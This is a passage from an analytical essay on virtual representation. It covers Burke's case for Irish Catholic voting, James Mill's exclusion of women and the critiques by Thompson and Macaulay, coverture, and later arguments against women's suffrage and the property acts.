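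This argument depends on candidates wanting Catholic votes, but Burke also needed Protestants not to fear those votes. He told Langrishe that they would make no noticeable difference to almost any election in the kingdom, even if Catholics could vote on the same terms as the most favoured Dissenters. If so, it is not obvious why a candidate would trouble to ask for them.

Even if Catholic votes rarely decide elections, candidates may still court Catholics when they are unsure how a contest will go. Suppose that a county has 1,000 Protestant voters and that 100 Catholics gain the vote. If the Protestants divide 600 to 400, the Catholics cannot change the result even by all voting for the loser. If the Protestants divide 530 to 470, the same 100 votes would give the loser a majority. A candidate who does not know how close the contest will be has a good reason to visit all 100 Catholics, though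 their votes usually will not change the result. Burke wanted candidates to make such visits. He said that the effect in the Catholics' favour would be "infinitely slow", but that it would be healing and would remove the stigma.

Burke treated the vote for Catholics as a question of prudence rather than a right, and advised that people asking Parliament for something should not behave too much like litigants. His reasons were mostly about the safety of the state. He called an excluded majority a "bank of discontent" on which any seditious group could draw. He cautiously estimated that Catholics were two thirds of the people and Dissenters half of the rest. On those figures, if exclusion drove the two groups together, five sixths of Ireland might want to change the constitution.

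Burke also pointed to Canada, whose Catholics had stayed loyal when the Protestant colonies to the south revolted. Parliament had since given Canadian landholders an elected assembly, regardless of religion. This example is weaker than he suggested, because Canadian Catholics were loyal before they had any members to elect. Their conduct is evidence that a Protestant state could safely tolerate Catholics, but it provides little evidence about the effect of giving them the vote.

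Burke wanted a narrow franchise. He called election by head count odious and was willing to let Parliament set the property qualification for Catholics a step or two above the existing one, although he preferred to err on the side of generosity. He wrote that the mass of people ought to have protection, security and even consideration, but ought not to predominate. Most Catholics would still have had no vote under such a plan. Burke expected propertied Catholics to supply the connection that the doctrine needed, while the poor would continue to depend on virtual representation.

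### Wales, Chester and Durham

Burke had used much the same reasoning seventeen years earlier, in his Speech on Conciliation with America of March 1775. In it, he identified three nearby territories that Parliament had governed while they sent it no members.

Wales was Burke's most useful example. For about two centuries, he said, England had tried to subdue the Welsh with penal laws, including a ban on sending them arms, but Wales had remained violent and unprofitable. Under Henry VIII, Parliament gave Wales its own members and the rights of English subjects, and the disorder subsided. The county of Chester petitioned the same king, complaining that Parliament's acts bound its people and had often harmed them while they had no members there, and it was given members too. Durham did not get members until the reign of Charles II.

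Wales, Chester and Durham all lay beside or among places that elected members. If nearness and common interest could make virtual representation work anywhere, they should have done so in Chester, yet earlier Parliaments had thought it insufficient there. Burke asked how it could then suffice for America, which was much larger and three thousand miles away. The argument is good against people who revere precedent, as most of his audience did. It is less secure as history. Henry VIII's government also reorganised the courts and administration of Wales, so Burke could not show how much of the peace that followed came from having members in the Commons.

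Burke did not propose American seats in the British Parliament, because he thought the ocean made them impossible. He wanted the colonial assemblies to grant money themselves, as they had done before. So where a group could not share in electing Parliament, Burke would leave its taxes to a body it did elect. Irish Catholics had no assembly of their own, so they needed the right to vote for the existing Irish Parliament.

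### The Relief Act of 1793 and Emancipation

The Irish Parliament refused Catholics the vote in 1792, but passed a smaller relief measure that Langrishe had introduced. A year later Britain was at war with France, and British ministers wanted to be sure of Catholic loyalty. Under pressure from London, the Irish Parliament passed the Relief Act of 1793, which let Catholics vote on the same terms as Protestants. In the counties, a Catholic man with a freehold worth forty shillings a year could now vote. Catholics still could not sit in Parliament.

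The act went further than the cautious version of Burke's plan, and the results supported part of his argument, his prediction that the franchise would attract property. In Ireland a lease for someone's lifetime counted as a freehold, so landlords now had a reason to grant such leases to Catholics, and they created large numbers of forty-shilling voters.

But these tenants voted in public, usually as their landlords told them. A candidate who wanted a hundred votes could get them by calling on one landlord, without getting to know the voters. Burke had assumed that a Catholic with a vote would be free to bargain with it, but the favours and obligations he had hoped for developed largely between candidates and landlords.

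This changed in the 1820s, after the Act of Union had merged the Irish Parliament into the British one. Daniel O'Connell, a Catholic barrister, built a mass movement demanding that Catholics be allowed to sit in Parliament. In 1826 Catholic freeholders in several counties voted against their landlords' candidates, and in 1828 the voters of County Clare elected O'Connell himself. He could not take his seat without swearing an oath that rejected Catholic doctrine. The government feared an uprising if it did nothing, so in 1829 it passed the Roman Catholic Relief Act, usually called Catholic Emancipation, which opened Parliament and most offices to Catholics. Burke had warned that a concession made "under the pressure of any necessity" could never be made well.

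On the same day, another act raised the freehold qualification for voting in Irish counties from forty shillings to ten pounds. Historians usually estimate that the county electorate fell from more than 200,000 to fewer than 40,000. The act took the vote from the poorer Catholics whose defiance had forced Parliament to admit wealthy ones.

A defender of this bargain could have used Burke to argue that the forty-shilling freeholder had lost his vote but gained virtual representation with an actual basis, since Catholics now had Catholic MPs and a body of Catholic voters with property. That is plausible if he mainly needed protection as a Catholic. But he was also a small tenant, and a Catholic landlord in Parliament might want higher rents just as much as a Protestant one. Whether the Emancipation settlement met Burke's conditions depends on whether the freeholder is classed as a Catholic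 or as a tenant.

### Economic interests or shared grievances

Pitkin would decide the matter by looking for a broad economic interest, since she reads Burke as holding that each locality or group has only one. This works well for Birmingham and Bristol but is harder to apply to Catholics. A Catholic linen merchant gained and lost by the same duties as a Protestant one, so on this reading he ought to have been well represented. But Burke said that a Catholic, "as a Catholic", had no virtual relation to any member.

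Melissa Williams (1996), in *Burkean “Descriptions” and Political Representation*, argues that readings like Pitkin's leave out an important part of Burke. She says he used "description" very loosely, for any set of people who shared an attribute, an interest or an opinion. Burke defended Irish Catholics and others whose common condition was not economic, which suggests to her that he was a contractarian who thought a government owes certain things to the people it governs. She also notes that virtual representation was mostly a Tory doctrine, used to defend the unequal distribution of seats, and that Burke more often pointed out where it failed. In VoegelinView's account of her view, a description has a claim to more representation when its members have grievances and are not thriving.

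One could defend Pitkin's reading by noting that the penal laws had kept Catholics from acquiring property, so religion in Ireland was partly an economic division and Catholics might count as an interest after all. But this defense does not explain Burke's remark that Protestants would mistreat Catholics out of pride and jealousy even if they had no interest in doing so. On that point the letter supports Williams, since a member could share every economic interest of a Catholic merchant and still be a bad guardian for him.

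Attention to grievances also helps to explain why Burke defended Catholics but resisted reform in England. In an undelivered 1782 speech on parliamentary reform, he asked what advantage places with many members had over places with few, "in security for freedom, in security for justice" or in prosperity (quoted in Williams's notes). By that test, Burke thought, English towns without members were doing as well as those with them, while the Catholics of Ireland plainly were not. The test's obvious weakness is that somebody has to judge whether a group is thriving, and Inglis later saw no grievance at all in Manchester because it was prosperous.

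### Weissberg and Mansbridge

Modern versions of Burke's idea do not depend on fixed interests, as his did. Weissberg (1978), in *Collective vs. Dyadic Representation in Congress*, criticized earlier research for studying pairs of one member and one district. He asked instead how well Congress as a whole represented the American people. Using probability theory and existing data on members and their constituencies, he concluded that citizens were probably better represented than the study of pairs implied.

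One of his odder claims, as Pârvu reports it, is that a member who misrepresents her own district can improve representation overall. Suppose five districts each favour a bill by 60 per cent to 40. If every member follows her district's majority, the bill passes five to none, and no member votes with the two fifths of the public who oppose it. If two members defy their districts, the vote is three to two, which matches public opinion exactly. Voters in those two districts can fairly complain about their members, but the chamber is more representative of the country as a whole.

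This would not have helped Irish Catholics. The random sample in Weissberg's comparison resembles the population because everyone has a chance of being in it, but the Irish Parliament drew its members and voters from the Protestant quarter of the population. Errors in one county could cancel errors in another, but a Catholic view could reach the chamber only if some Protestants already held it. In Congress, other districts can make up for a bad member because people of most kinds vote in some of them. Burke insisted that virtual representation have this basis in actual representation. According to Pârvu, Weissberg also treated electoral control as a necessary part of good representation.

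Mansbridge's surrogate representation also usually has a basis in actual representation. A citizen can send money or petitions to a sympathetic member from another district or work on the member's campaign, and enough voters in that district may agree with her to decide the election. The member therefore has reasons to keep defending their common cause. If nobody who shares the citizen's condition can vote anywhere, the member loses those reasons, and the citizen can rely only on the member's goodwill.

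Mansbridge (2003), in *Rethinking Representation*, accepts that surrogate representation does not meet the usual standard of accountability, in which voters hold a member to her promises. She would instead judge it by the whole system. As Pârvu quotes her, she asks whether the legislature represents each conflicting interest in proportion to its numbers, and whether members hear every important perspective when they deliberate. Ireland in 1792 fails that test badly, since three quarters of its people could not vote for anyone. Burke's remedy would probably have failed it too, because he wanted Catholic voters to be few enough that almost no election would turn out differently.

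## James Mill's claim that women's interests are included in men's

Burke thought a group's guardian had to share its interests and its feelings. James Mill argued that children and nearly all women needed no representation because other people's interests already included theirs. He made this claim in a few lines of an essay that otherwise attacked virtual representation.

Mill, a Scot who worked for the East India Company, was for years Jeremy Bentham's closest political ally. Bentham, the utilitarian philosopher, held that laws should aim at the greatest happiness of the greatest number. Mill's essay *Government* appeared in an 1820 supplement to the Encyclopaedia Britannica, and reformers later reprinted it to give away. Its main targets, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *James Mill*, were the Tories and Whigs who defended virtual representation. Mill thought that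 members elected by a few people would serve those people, and that Parliament would pursue the public's interest only if the public, or a much larger part of it, had the vote.

### From selfish rulers to a wide franchise

Mill reasoned from human nature and used very few examples. His argument went roughly like this:

1. Most of what people want takes labour, and labour is unpleasant, so people will live off the labour of others if they can. Government exists to stop them.
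2. Anyone with unchecked power over others will use it for himself, whether he is a king or one of a ruling class.
3. Only the community as a whole has no interest in plundering the community. But it cannot govern directly, because people would have no time left to work, so it has to choose representatives to check those in power.
4. Representatives will also abuse power if they keep it for long. They need short terms and frequent elections, so that they expect to go back to living under the laws they make.
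5. Representatives will serve whoever chooses them, so the people who choose must have the same interest as the community.

Mill held a very strong form of the second premise. In *Government*, he wrote that a man given power over others "will make use of it for an evil purpose", to make them "the abject instruments of his will". He thought unchecked rulers would reduce their subjects to a condition at least as bad as that of the enslaved people of the West Indies.

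These steps, along with Mill's belief that each person was the best judge of his own interests, seem to lead to a vote for every adult. But Mill then asked how small the electorate could be and still share the community's interest. In the passage printed in Liberty Fund's *James Mill on Women and Representative Government*, he said that people whose interests were "indisputably included" in those of others "may be struck off without inconvenience". His examples included children up to a certain age, whose interests were involved in their parents', and women, because the interests of "almost all" of them were involved in those of their fathers or husbands.

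Mill treated younger men similarly. He argued that an electorate of men over forty would be safe because few laws could benefit them without benefiting everyone else, and because most older men had sons and counted their sons' interests as part of their own. This claim is weaker than the one about women and does less damage if it is wrong, because younger men will eventually turn forty and older men remember being young. But the two groups' interests can still conflict, as when men over forty vote for a war that younger men will have to fight.

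Mill argued that a high property qualification would create a small class of voters, each of whom could live off several other people. A low one would give a majority the vote, and each voter would then gain little from oppressing the rest. If voters outnumbered non-voters by two to one, each voter could get at most half of what could be taken from one person. Mill thought the benefits of good government would probably be worth more to him than that.

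The same arithmetic works against Mill's argument when it includes women and children. By William Thompson's rough count in *Appeal of One Half the Human Race* (1825), about half the population was under twenty-one, and about half the adults were women. Even if every adult man could vote, there would be three people without a vote for each voter. With a minimum age of forty, there would be many more per voter. If a man can exploit women and children as he can exploit other men, Mill's electorate is the kind of small class he warned against, one tempted to exploit everyone else. He could avoid this conclusion only by showing that a husband or father had nothing to gain by exploiting women and children.

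This claim is the main difficulty in the essay. Mill said that people abuse power over others unless something checks them, and in 1820 few people in England had more power over another adult than a husband had over his wife. Yet Mill exempted husbands and fathers from the rule without evidence that they behaved differently from kings. He also contradicted his view that people are the best judges of their own interests, since a man would now be judging his wife's. His exemption therefore assumed that men would both want to protect women's interests and know what those interests were, though he had refused to assume the same of the unreformed House of Commons and the people it claimed to represent.

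### Overlapping, coinciding and contained interests

Mill used "included" and "involved" as if they meant the same thing. These words could describe at least three different relations, which give a guardian quite different reasons to behave well.

Two people's interests partly overlap when some measures help or hurt them both and others help one at the other's expense. Under English common law, for example, a married woman's wages belonged to her husband. If she spun yarn at home, both of them gained when the price of yarn rose, and he would have voted against a duty that lowered it. But a law that let her keep her wages would have cost him that money. Parliament, which only men elected, did not pass such a law until 1870.

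Interests coincide when every measure likely to come up affects both people in the same direction. A weaver and his wife who live on one wage and eat the same meals both want cheap bread, low rent and steady work. On these subjects he can represent her well even if he does not like her. But their interests coincide only because of how they live. If he spends the wage on drink, cheap bread may do her little good. A proposal for pensions that stop when the husband dies would divide their interests even if they lived together contentedly, since she might need the money for another twenty years.

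One person's interest is contained in another's when whatever is good or bad for the first is, for that reason, good or bad for the second. For example, a father who loves his daughter is worse off if she is unhappy, even if her unhappiness affects him in no other way. Mill's word "included" suggests this relation, but the relation doesn't guarantee that the father will protect his daughter's interest, because his own interest contains other things too.

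Suppose a father has a farm worth £1,200 whole but only £900 if divided between his son and two daughters. Parliament is considering a law that would require equal shares. The father cares equally about all three children, and values a pound for any of them as much as a pound for himself. Under the law, each child would get £300. Without it, he can leave the whole farm to his son, and the family will have £1,200. He therefore opposes the law, even though its defeat would cost each daughter £300. His interest includes his daughters' inheritances, but his son's larger gain outweighs their loss.

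Even if a man's interests include a woman's, he can be relied on to protect hers only if he has no competing interest that could outweigh them. Mill needed this to be true of nearly every father and husband, on every question Parliament might decide.

Thompson also asked why, if men and women had the same interests, women should be the ones to lose the vote. If a weaver's interests coincide with his wife's, she could just as well vote for both of them, and Mill could strike off the men without inconvenience. To justify excluding only women, Mill had to show that men's interests included women's but not the reverse. Yet a wife who depended on her husband's wage had, if anything, more reason to want him to prosper than he had to want the same for her.

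### Thompson and Wheeler's answer

Thompson, the son of a wealthy merchant and landowner, was born in Cork in 1775 and became a pioneer of British socialism and co-operative economics, according to La Vie des idées (2019). Anna Wheeler was a self-taught philosopher who had left an abusive marriage to an alcoholic, according to Duke University Libraries' *Appeal of one half the human race*. In the book's opening letter to her, Thompson said that she had written a few of the pages herself and that the rest were their "joint property", with him as her interpreter and scribe. He also claimed that Mill had been asked to drop or soften the paragraph on women by someone he ought to have obeyed, presumably Bentham, and had refused.

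Thompson first argued that if men use their power kindly towards women and children, as Mill's exception assumes, they use it kindly towards three quarters of the human race. Selfishness would then seem to be the exception, and Mill would lose his reason for giving men the vote. Thompson said Mill must either admit women's claim to protection or give up men's.

Thompson did not think that men were selfish by nature. In his view people wanted to be happy, and they used power badly when they didn't understand how their happiness depended on other people's, or when they felt no sympathy for those people. But he thought this was true of almost all men in 1825, so he accepted Mill's premise as a description of how they behaved. He thought it applied especially to how men treated women, because men had less in common with women than with each other, and so felt less sympathy for them, and because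 women were less able to resist. Some men were brutal in politics and kind at home, but Thompson suspected that this kindness was usually selfishness extended to everything a man owned, including "women, children, horses, and furniture".

He then took three groups of women separately, because their circumstances differed.

Thompson's easiest case against Mill was women who had neither a husband nor a father to represent them, including widows, women who never married, and younger women who had lost their fathers or left home. Mill had said only that the interests of "almost all" women were involved in men's, but he excluded all of them from the vote. Thompson compared this to a court that finds Mill on a country walk with a dozen smugglers and sentences all thirteen men to transportation, including the innocent Mill, because almost all of them have broken the law.

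Thompson guessed that these women made up between a sixth and a quarter of all adults, or between a third and a half of adult women. He gave no source for the figure, but it is hard to reconcile with "almost all". His point does not depend on the number, because on Mill's own account nobody represented these women. Thompson thought they needed votes more than men did. A man without money might have strength or a trade, but these women usually had less of all three, and many also lost time and earnings to childbearing. Mill's principle does not resolve this problem, though he could have given these women the vote without abandoning it.

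The second group was adult daughters living with their fathers, whom Thompson compared with their brothers. A son often worked in his father's business, shared his pleasures and talked politics with him, while a daughter had to ask permission to go for a walk. If fathers felt close enough to any of their children to represent them, he argued, it would be their sons, and nobody proposed to take the vote from sons for that reason. The law also ended a father's control over both sons and daughters when they came of age. Thompson took this as a sign that even legislators saw some conflict of interest between fathers and their children.

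The comparison with sons is less damaging to Mill than Thompson supposed. Mill applied the same reasoning to men under forty, who he said could safely go without votes partly because their fathers cared about them. However, sons would be excluded only until they turned forty, while daughters would be excluded for life.

Thompson's best example of a neglected daughter was the illegitimate one. Her father often had legitimate children too, who competed with her for his money and attention. The public shamed her for his conduct but excused him. An illegitimate son at least had a claim to political rights of his own when he grew up.

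Mill's claim was most plausible for wives, since a husband and wife usually shared one household and one income. Thompson replied that the law of marriage was evidence against the claim. An unmarried adult woman had most of the civil rights of a man but lost them when she married. Her husband could confine her to the house, and she had to vow to obey him. Thompson argued that husbands would not need such powers if they had the same interests as their wives.

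A defender could reply that people with the same aims still disagree about how to achieve them, so someone must decide. This might justify giving the husband the final word on where the family should live, but it does not explain why he should own his wife's wages. Thompson also doubted that marriage should be called a "contract," because men had set its terms without women's consent and most women had to accept them or starve. He thought the law of marriage resembled the laws of slavery in this respect.

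### Macaulay's attack

Thomas Babington Macaulay, a young Whig writer, attacked Mill's essay in the *Edinburgh Review* of March 1829 (collected in *The Miscellaneous Writings and Speeches of Lord Macaulay, Vol. 2*, 2000). He wanted moderate reform of Parliament and feared that Mill's followers would discredit it. His main complaint was that Mill had deduced a whole science of politics from a few assumptions about human nature, when he should have looked at how governments actually behaved.

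Mill admitted in the essay that experience seemed divided about absolute monarchy. Absolute monarchs had been a scourge in Rome and Morocco, but the people of Denmark had chosen to have one and were as well governed as anyone in Europe. Mill took this as a reason to rely on deduction, but Macaulay thought it showed that the deduction was wrong.

Macaulay produced a proof of his own to show how easily Mill's method could yield any result. It started from the premise that rulers avoid what gives them pain. Mill had written elsewhere that other people's bad opinion was among the worst pains a person could suffer, and that people thought badly of whatever hurt them. It followed that no ruler would ever hurt his people. Macaulay did not believe this conclusion. He argued that people have some desires that lead them to harm others and some that lead them to please others, so how a ruler will behave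 is a question of degree, and reasoning from only one set of desires cannot settle it.

Macaulay used Mill's own paragraph on women against him, arguing that if Mill could simply assert that a woman's interest was involved in her husband's, someone else could assert that the people's interest was involved in the king's. He pointed out that men in most of the world treated women as servants or worse. He allowed that a respectable Englishman might have the same interest as his wife, but only because he liked to see her happy, or at least did not want the neighbours to think him mean. If such feelings were enough to protect wives from husbands, he argued, they might also restrain kings and aristocrats, and Mill's case against monarchy and aristocracy would fail.

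Thompson and Macaulay both saw that Mill's exemption for husbands contradicted his premise. Thompson kept the premise as a description of men in 1825 and rejected the exemption, while Macaulay used the exemption to reject the premise. Macaulay was not campaigning for women's votes, and he defended virtual representation himself.

Macaulay was right that Mill's premise was too strong. Plenty of husbands and some kings treat people well when nothing forces them to. But the case for a vote still holds if many people abuse unchecked power and their victims cannot reliably identify them in advance. A woman choosing a husband in 1829 faced roughly this problem, and she could rarely leave him if she chose badly. This weaker premise is consistent with Macaulay's examples and still supports Thompson's conclusion.

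Macaulay also relied a good deal on neighbours' opinion to protect wives, but it can do so only if the neighbours disapprove of what the husband does. In Thompson's example of illegitimate daughters, the neighbours blamed the child, and her father had little to fear from them.

### How much of this Mill actually meant

In Mill's partial defence, he wrote only that women "may" be struck off without inconvenience. His eldest son, John Stuart Mill, reports in his *Autobiography* (1873) that James Mill denied having argued for women's exclusion. On this account, he was asking how far Parliament could restrict the vote, if it was going to do so, without losing the security for good government. He had said the same of men under forty, and nobody thought he wanted to disfranchise them for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a less favourable reading, in which Mill publicly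 advocated the vote for male heads of household over forty but was more democratic in private.

The wording supports the son's account of what his father was asking. But Thompson and Macaulay attacked James Mill's claim that exclusion would do no harm, and a defender of exclusion needs only that claim from him. If women lose nothing by having no vote, almost any reason is enough to withhold it, including habit, and later opponents of women's suffrage had many other reasons.

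The second defence is that Mill was writing for a campaign. In 1820 most men could not vote, and demanding votes for women might have made it easier to dismiss the demand for men's votes. Thompson had some sympathy with this motive, and thought that some reformers had kept quiet about women out of prudence. But Mill's essay did mention women, and Thompson pointed out that if it had not, readers could have supposed that its argument applied to them too.

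John Stuart Mill thought his father should have given Macaulay a defence of this kind by saying, "I was not writing a scientific treatise on politics." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Mill could not have said this consistently, because he believed that a reform was worth having only if a scientific theory of politics supported it. When he did answer Macaulay, in a later book aimed at another critic, he repeated that rulers act mainly from self-interest, the premise that made his paragraph on women so hard to defend.

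James Mill's son, John Stuart Mill, rejected the paragraph even on its mildest reading and called it the worst his father ever wrote. In his *Autobiography* he said that women's interests were included in men's no more than subjects' interests were included in their king's. He added that he and the other young followers of Bentham had disagreed with his father about this, and that Bentham was on their side. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), he also dated his belief in equality between the sexes to the time when he first had any opinions on politics.

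John Stuart Mill also came to think that Macaulay had been partly right about method. He decided that good government needed more than an identity of interest between rulers and ruled, and that elections alone could not secure that identity. This criticism of the essay was more serious than the complaint about women, because James Mill could have dealt with that complaint by deleting a few lines.

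### Children

Children are a harder case for Mill's critics. If people should have a vote whenever others cannot be relied on to guard their interests, then six-year-olds should have one, because parents do not always do so for their children. In 1819, a year before Mill's essay, Parliament barred cotton mills from employing children under nine. The law restrained the mill owners, but parents had been taking the children's wages. Thompson cited the need for laws against parental abuse as proof that parents and children did not have identical interests.

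Thompson said that there were good reasons to exclude children, but that Mill had not used them. Young children, he argued, do not know enough to use political power for their own good or anyone else's, and they should go without it only until they develop that ability. Mill could not have used this reason for women, and Thompson thought he had invented the identity of interest because he needed a reason that covered both groups.

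The sufficiency premise is at least plausible for babies, who have no judgment to override, whereas a guardian who votes in place of a widow overrides hers. Children's exclusion is also temporary and applies to everyone in turn. But neither point makes parents more trustworthy. An infant is more completely in someone else's power than any wife was, so by Mill's second premise the infant's position should have worried him more.

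Mill's own family is an example of how a father can include his child's interests in his own and still serve them badly because he doesn't understand them. Thompson wondered in print how Mill's principles affected his conduct at home. In 1806, soon after John's birth, Mill had challenged an acquaintance with a baby son to "a fair race" to see who could educate his boy better. He taught John Latin, Greek, history and political economy every day. John Stuart Mill later wrote that he grew up "in the absence of love and in the presence of fear" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and at about twenty he fell into a long dejection. James Mill certainly treated his son's success as part of his own and cared intensely about it, but he seems to have known much less about what made the boy happy. One unusual family proves nothing about parents in general.

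The argument from incapacity also weakens as children grow up. A boy of sixteen who worked in a mill and paid duties on his tea might have understood those duties as well as his father did. Any fixed voting age excludes some people who can judge and admits some who cannot. Until they reach that age, children depend on adults other than their parents to notice when their parents fail them. The act of 1819 had no inspectors to enforce it, and mill owners widely ignored it until Parliament appointed inspectors in 1833.

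## The household vote and the case against women's suffrage

James Mill's critics had asked why anyone should believe that a husband's interests included his wife's. Later opponents of women's suffrage could at least point to coverture, a rule of English common law that most American states inherited. Under coverture, a woman's legal existence merged with her husband's when she married. William Blackstone wrote in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765), which generations of lawyers studied, that "the husband and wife are one person in law."

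The law treated a married couple as one person, and in practice that person was the husband. He owned his wife's money, furniture and wages. He managed her land and kept the rents, but he could not sell it outright without her consent. She could not make a contract or sue anyone in her own name, and he had custody of their children. In return he had to support her, and he became liable for any debts she had when they married. None of these rules applied to a widow or an adult single woman. She could own a mill and sue its customers, and she had to pay taxes on its profits.

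Coverture made it easy to think that a household needed only one vote. British voters generally had to own or occupy property, and a wife usually had none in law. A wife who relied on her husband for food and shelter might vote as he told her, which would in effect give him two votes and a bachelor one. (John Adams had said much the same about poor men and their employers.) These practical points rested on a more general idea that a household had a single political interest and its head could speak for it.

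Coverture is poor evidence that husbands and wives shared the same interests. It settled which spouse held the couple's rights, and it applied equally to couples who hated each other. Judges also dropped the legal fiction that spouses were one person when they needed to. For example, they hanged a wife who committed murder, not her husband. The law had itself created much of the dependence that supposedly made wives unfit to vote.

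### Households without a man

Even if every husband spoke for his wife, many households had no husband. In 1867 the government's Reform Bill was about to give the vote to male householders in the towns. On 20 May John Stuart Mill, then MP for Westminster, proposed replacing "man" in the bill with "person", in a speech the Journal of Liberal History prints as *John Stuart Mill on votes for women*. Because coverture kept wives from qualifying as householders, his amendment would have given the vote only to widows and single women. Mill admitted that wives were "not directly interested" in it.

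Anyone who believed in one vote per household should have welcomed John Stuart Mill's amendment. A widow with a farm headed a household and paid its taxes, but no man cast a vote for it. Mill's wife, Harriet Taylor Mill, had already pointed out in *Enfranchisement of Women* (1851) that many unmarried women paid taxes, although the English claimed to believe that taxation and representation should go together. The Commons rejected the amendment by 196 votes to 73, so most of the members who voted either did not hold the household theory or did not apply it consistently.

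Opponents could still say that fathers and brothers represented single women. Mill attributed to them the claim that women's interests were "safe in the hands of their fathers, husbands, and brothers", and replied that people said this of every unrepresented class. A cotton manufacturer and his workmen both gained from a high price for calico, and both wanted lower taxes, so on this reasoning the manufacturer already represented the workmen. The House was about to give many such workmen the vote despite this argument, so it could hardly use the same argument to exclude women.

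Mill also gave examples of men failing to protect the interests of women who had to support themselves. Christ's Hospital, a charity school endowed expressly for both sexes, was educating 1,100 boys and 26 girls. The Society of Apothecaries was the only route into the medical profession open to Elizabeth Garrett, and after admitting her it barred other women. Incentives seem to explain both cases. The school's governors lost nothing by neglecting girls, and the apothecaries gained by keeping out competitors. The vote would not have given women a seat on either body, but Parliament could regulate both, and its members did not need women's votes to be re-elected.

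### What the opponents argued

Many opponents of women's suffrage made little use of the claim that men represented women. In June 1889 the London magazine *The Nineteenth Century* published *An Appeal Against Female Suffrage*, organised by the novelist Mary Ward and signed by 104 women. The signatories wanted the fullest possible development of women's powers and education, and they welcomed the votes and seats that women had recently gained on school boards and the boards that ran poor relief. But they thought Parliament was different because it directed the army, the navy, the merchant fleet and heavy industry, where men did the work. They argued that women's ordinary experience could never supply "such materials for sound judgement as are open to men" on foreign policy or constitutional change.

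The Press, a New Zealand newspaper, found this convincing. It argued that an opposition party moderates its criticism because it may soon have to govern, whereas women would vote on policies they would never have to carry out. This argument is somewhat persuasive about war, but less so about most of what Parliament did, since a banker who voted on mining regulations would never have to dig coal either. Mill had made a similar point in 1867, when he described political freedom as control over the people who make politics their business by those who do not.

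Ward and her fellow signatories argued from separate spheres, the idea that men and women are suited to different kinds of work. They claimed that men knew more than women about the navy, but this does not show that men knew what women wanted or would act on it, as virtual representation requires. The signatories' support for local votes is also hard to reconcile with the household theory, because a husband who represented his wife in parliamentary elections would presumably represent her in school board elections too. Their argument also did not cover everything Parliament did, since they agreed that women had good judgment about education, the poor and the sick, and Parliament made the laws on all of these.

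Opponents of women's suffrage came closer to virtual representation in a passage that the Auckland Star quoted in *Do Women Want Votes?* (1889). They said women already had an influence on politics "fully proportioned" to the part they could take in it. But influence over a voter means only that he may listen. Mill had remarked that rich people also had a great deal of indirect influence, and nobody proposed to take away their votes because of it.

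Other opponents argued from physical force. Goldwin Smith, an English historian who had settled in Canada, had signed a petition for women's suffrage at Mill's request, but by 1874 he had changed his mind. He argued that law ultimately depends on force, which men supply, and that if women outvoted men on a question men cared about, the men might refuse to enforce the result. In *The Unexpurgated Case Against Woman Suffrage* (1913), the bacteriologist Almroth Wright put women's "disability in the matter of physical force" first among his arguments against conceding the vote. But elections had never matched votes to strength, since frail old men could vote and few private soldiers could. The argument also doesn't show that the strong will take care of the weak, and if anything it gives the weak another reason to worry.

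The American writer Susan Fenimore Cooper openly defended women's subordination in *Female Suffrage* (1870), arguing that men were stronger and slightly more intelligent and that Christian teaching supported it. The associations that American women later formed against suffrage relied more on arguments about the household. In a leaflet, the National Association Opposed to Woman Suffrage, founded in 1911, told voters that four fifths of the women eligible to vote were married and "can only double or annul their husbands' votes". The associations also argued that women did more good outside the political parties, because legislators could not dismiss them as partisans.

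The opponents' simplest argument was that most women did not want the vote. The 104 signatures were some evidence of this, although another New Zealand article, *Advocates of Female Suffrage*, described the signatories as "mostly distinguished as the wives of their husbands". It also reported that more than 2,000 women supported a reply published in the *Fortnightly Review* the next month. According to the Auckland Star, the only fair solution was to ask women in a ballot whether they wanted the vote. Massachusetts came close to this with a non-binding referendum in 1895. Of more than half a million eligible women, only about 23,000 took part, and more than 22,000 voted yes. Opponents had advised women to stay at home, so each side could claim that the result supported its position.

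People's silence is especially hard to interpret when speaking up could harm them. Harriet Taylor Mill compared women to tenants who vote as their landlords wish, and observed that a woman's comfort and reputation usually depended on the goodwill of the men whose power she would be criticising. She added that if women naturally preferred dependence, nobody would need a law to enforce it. This is a good argument against the legal exclusion, though it doesn't show how many women secretly wanted the vote. A woman who does not want to vote can stay at home on polling day, and her indifference is no evidence that male relatives represent a woman who does.

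### The Married Women's Property Acts

The women who signed the Appeal also argued that Parliament had corrected the main legal injustices to women over the previous fifty years and seemed willing to deal with the rest. This was the best evidence on their side, because it concerned what men had done as guardians of women's interests. Parliament let wives keep their earnings in 1870, and in 1882 it let them own and dispose of all kinds of property as if they were single. Men alone had elected both Parliaments, and many were husbands who stood to lose control of money. American legislatures had passed similar laws, beginning with Mississippi's in 1839.

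*John Bright on Female Suffrage* relies on men's general goodwill. Bright, a radical MP for Birmingham, had voted with Mill in 1867 but spoke against a suffrage bill in April 1876. He complained that its promoters wanted to protect women from "the tyranny of a Parliament of men" and had only flimsy facts to support their case. Millions of men, he said, were giving up their leisure and health to keep women and children in comfort.

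The property acts are good evidence against James Mill's premise that people always use unchecked power for themselves. Whether the acts also show that guardianship worked depends on how they came about.

Women campaigned for married women's property rights for a generation. In 1856 Barbara Leigh Smith and other women organised petitions that collected more than twenty thousand signatures. A bill failed the next year, and Parliament instead passed a divorce act that protected the property of deserted or legally separated wives. A new committee formed in the 1860s. After the House of Lords cut down the bill of 1870, campaigners kept up the pressure until the full act passed in 1882.

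Members of Parliament knew the danger that the common law posed to a wife's property. They came largely from the richer classes, which, as Mill pointed out in 1867, had long protected their own daughters with marriage settlements that put a bride's property in the hands of trustees for her use. A defender of virtual representation therefore cannot reasonably excuse these members by replying that guardians may need petitions to learn what is wrong.

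Dulany's shared-burden test helps to explain the delay, because wealthy fathers had already paid for settlements that protected their daughters' property from the common law. A settlement was worth the fees for a bride with £10,000, but it was no use to a laundress whose only property was next week's wages. Her father could not afford one, and before 1867 he probably had no vote either. Affection for their daughters did lead some men to guard women against other men, but they did so mostly through private arrangements, which left members of Parliament with less reason to change the law for everyone else.

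The same pattern appears in New York, where landed families who worried about sons-in-law and their creditors helped to pass the state's first married women's property act in 1848, alongside women who had petitioned for it. The act covered property a wife brought to the marriage or inherited, but not her wages. A second act, in 1860, added wages and gave mothers an equal right to the guardianship of their children. The legislature repealed the guardianship right two years later, while women's rights campaigners had suspended their meetings because of the Civil War. The repeal shows how easily a legislature could withdraw a favour from people who could not vote, though one episode cannot prove that the campaigners' absence caused it.

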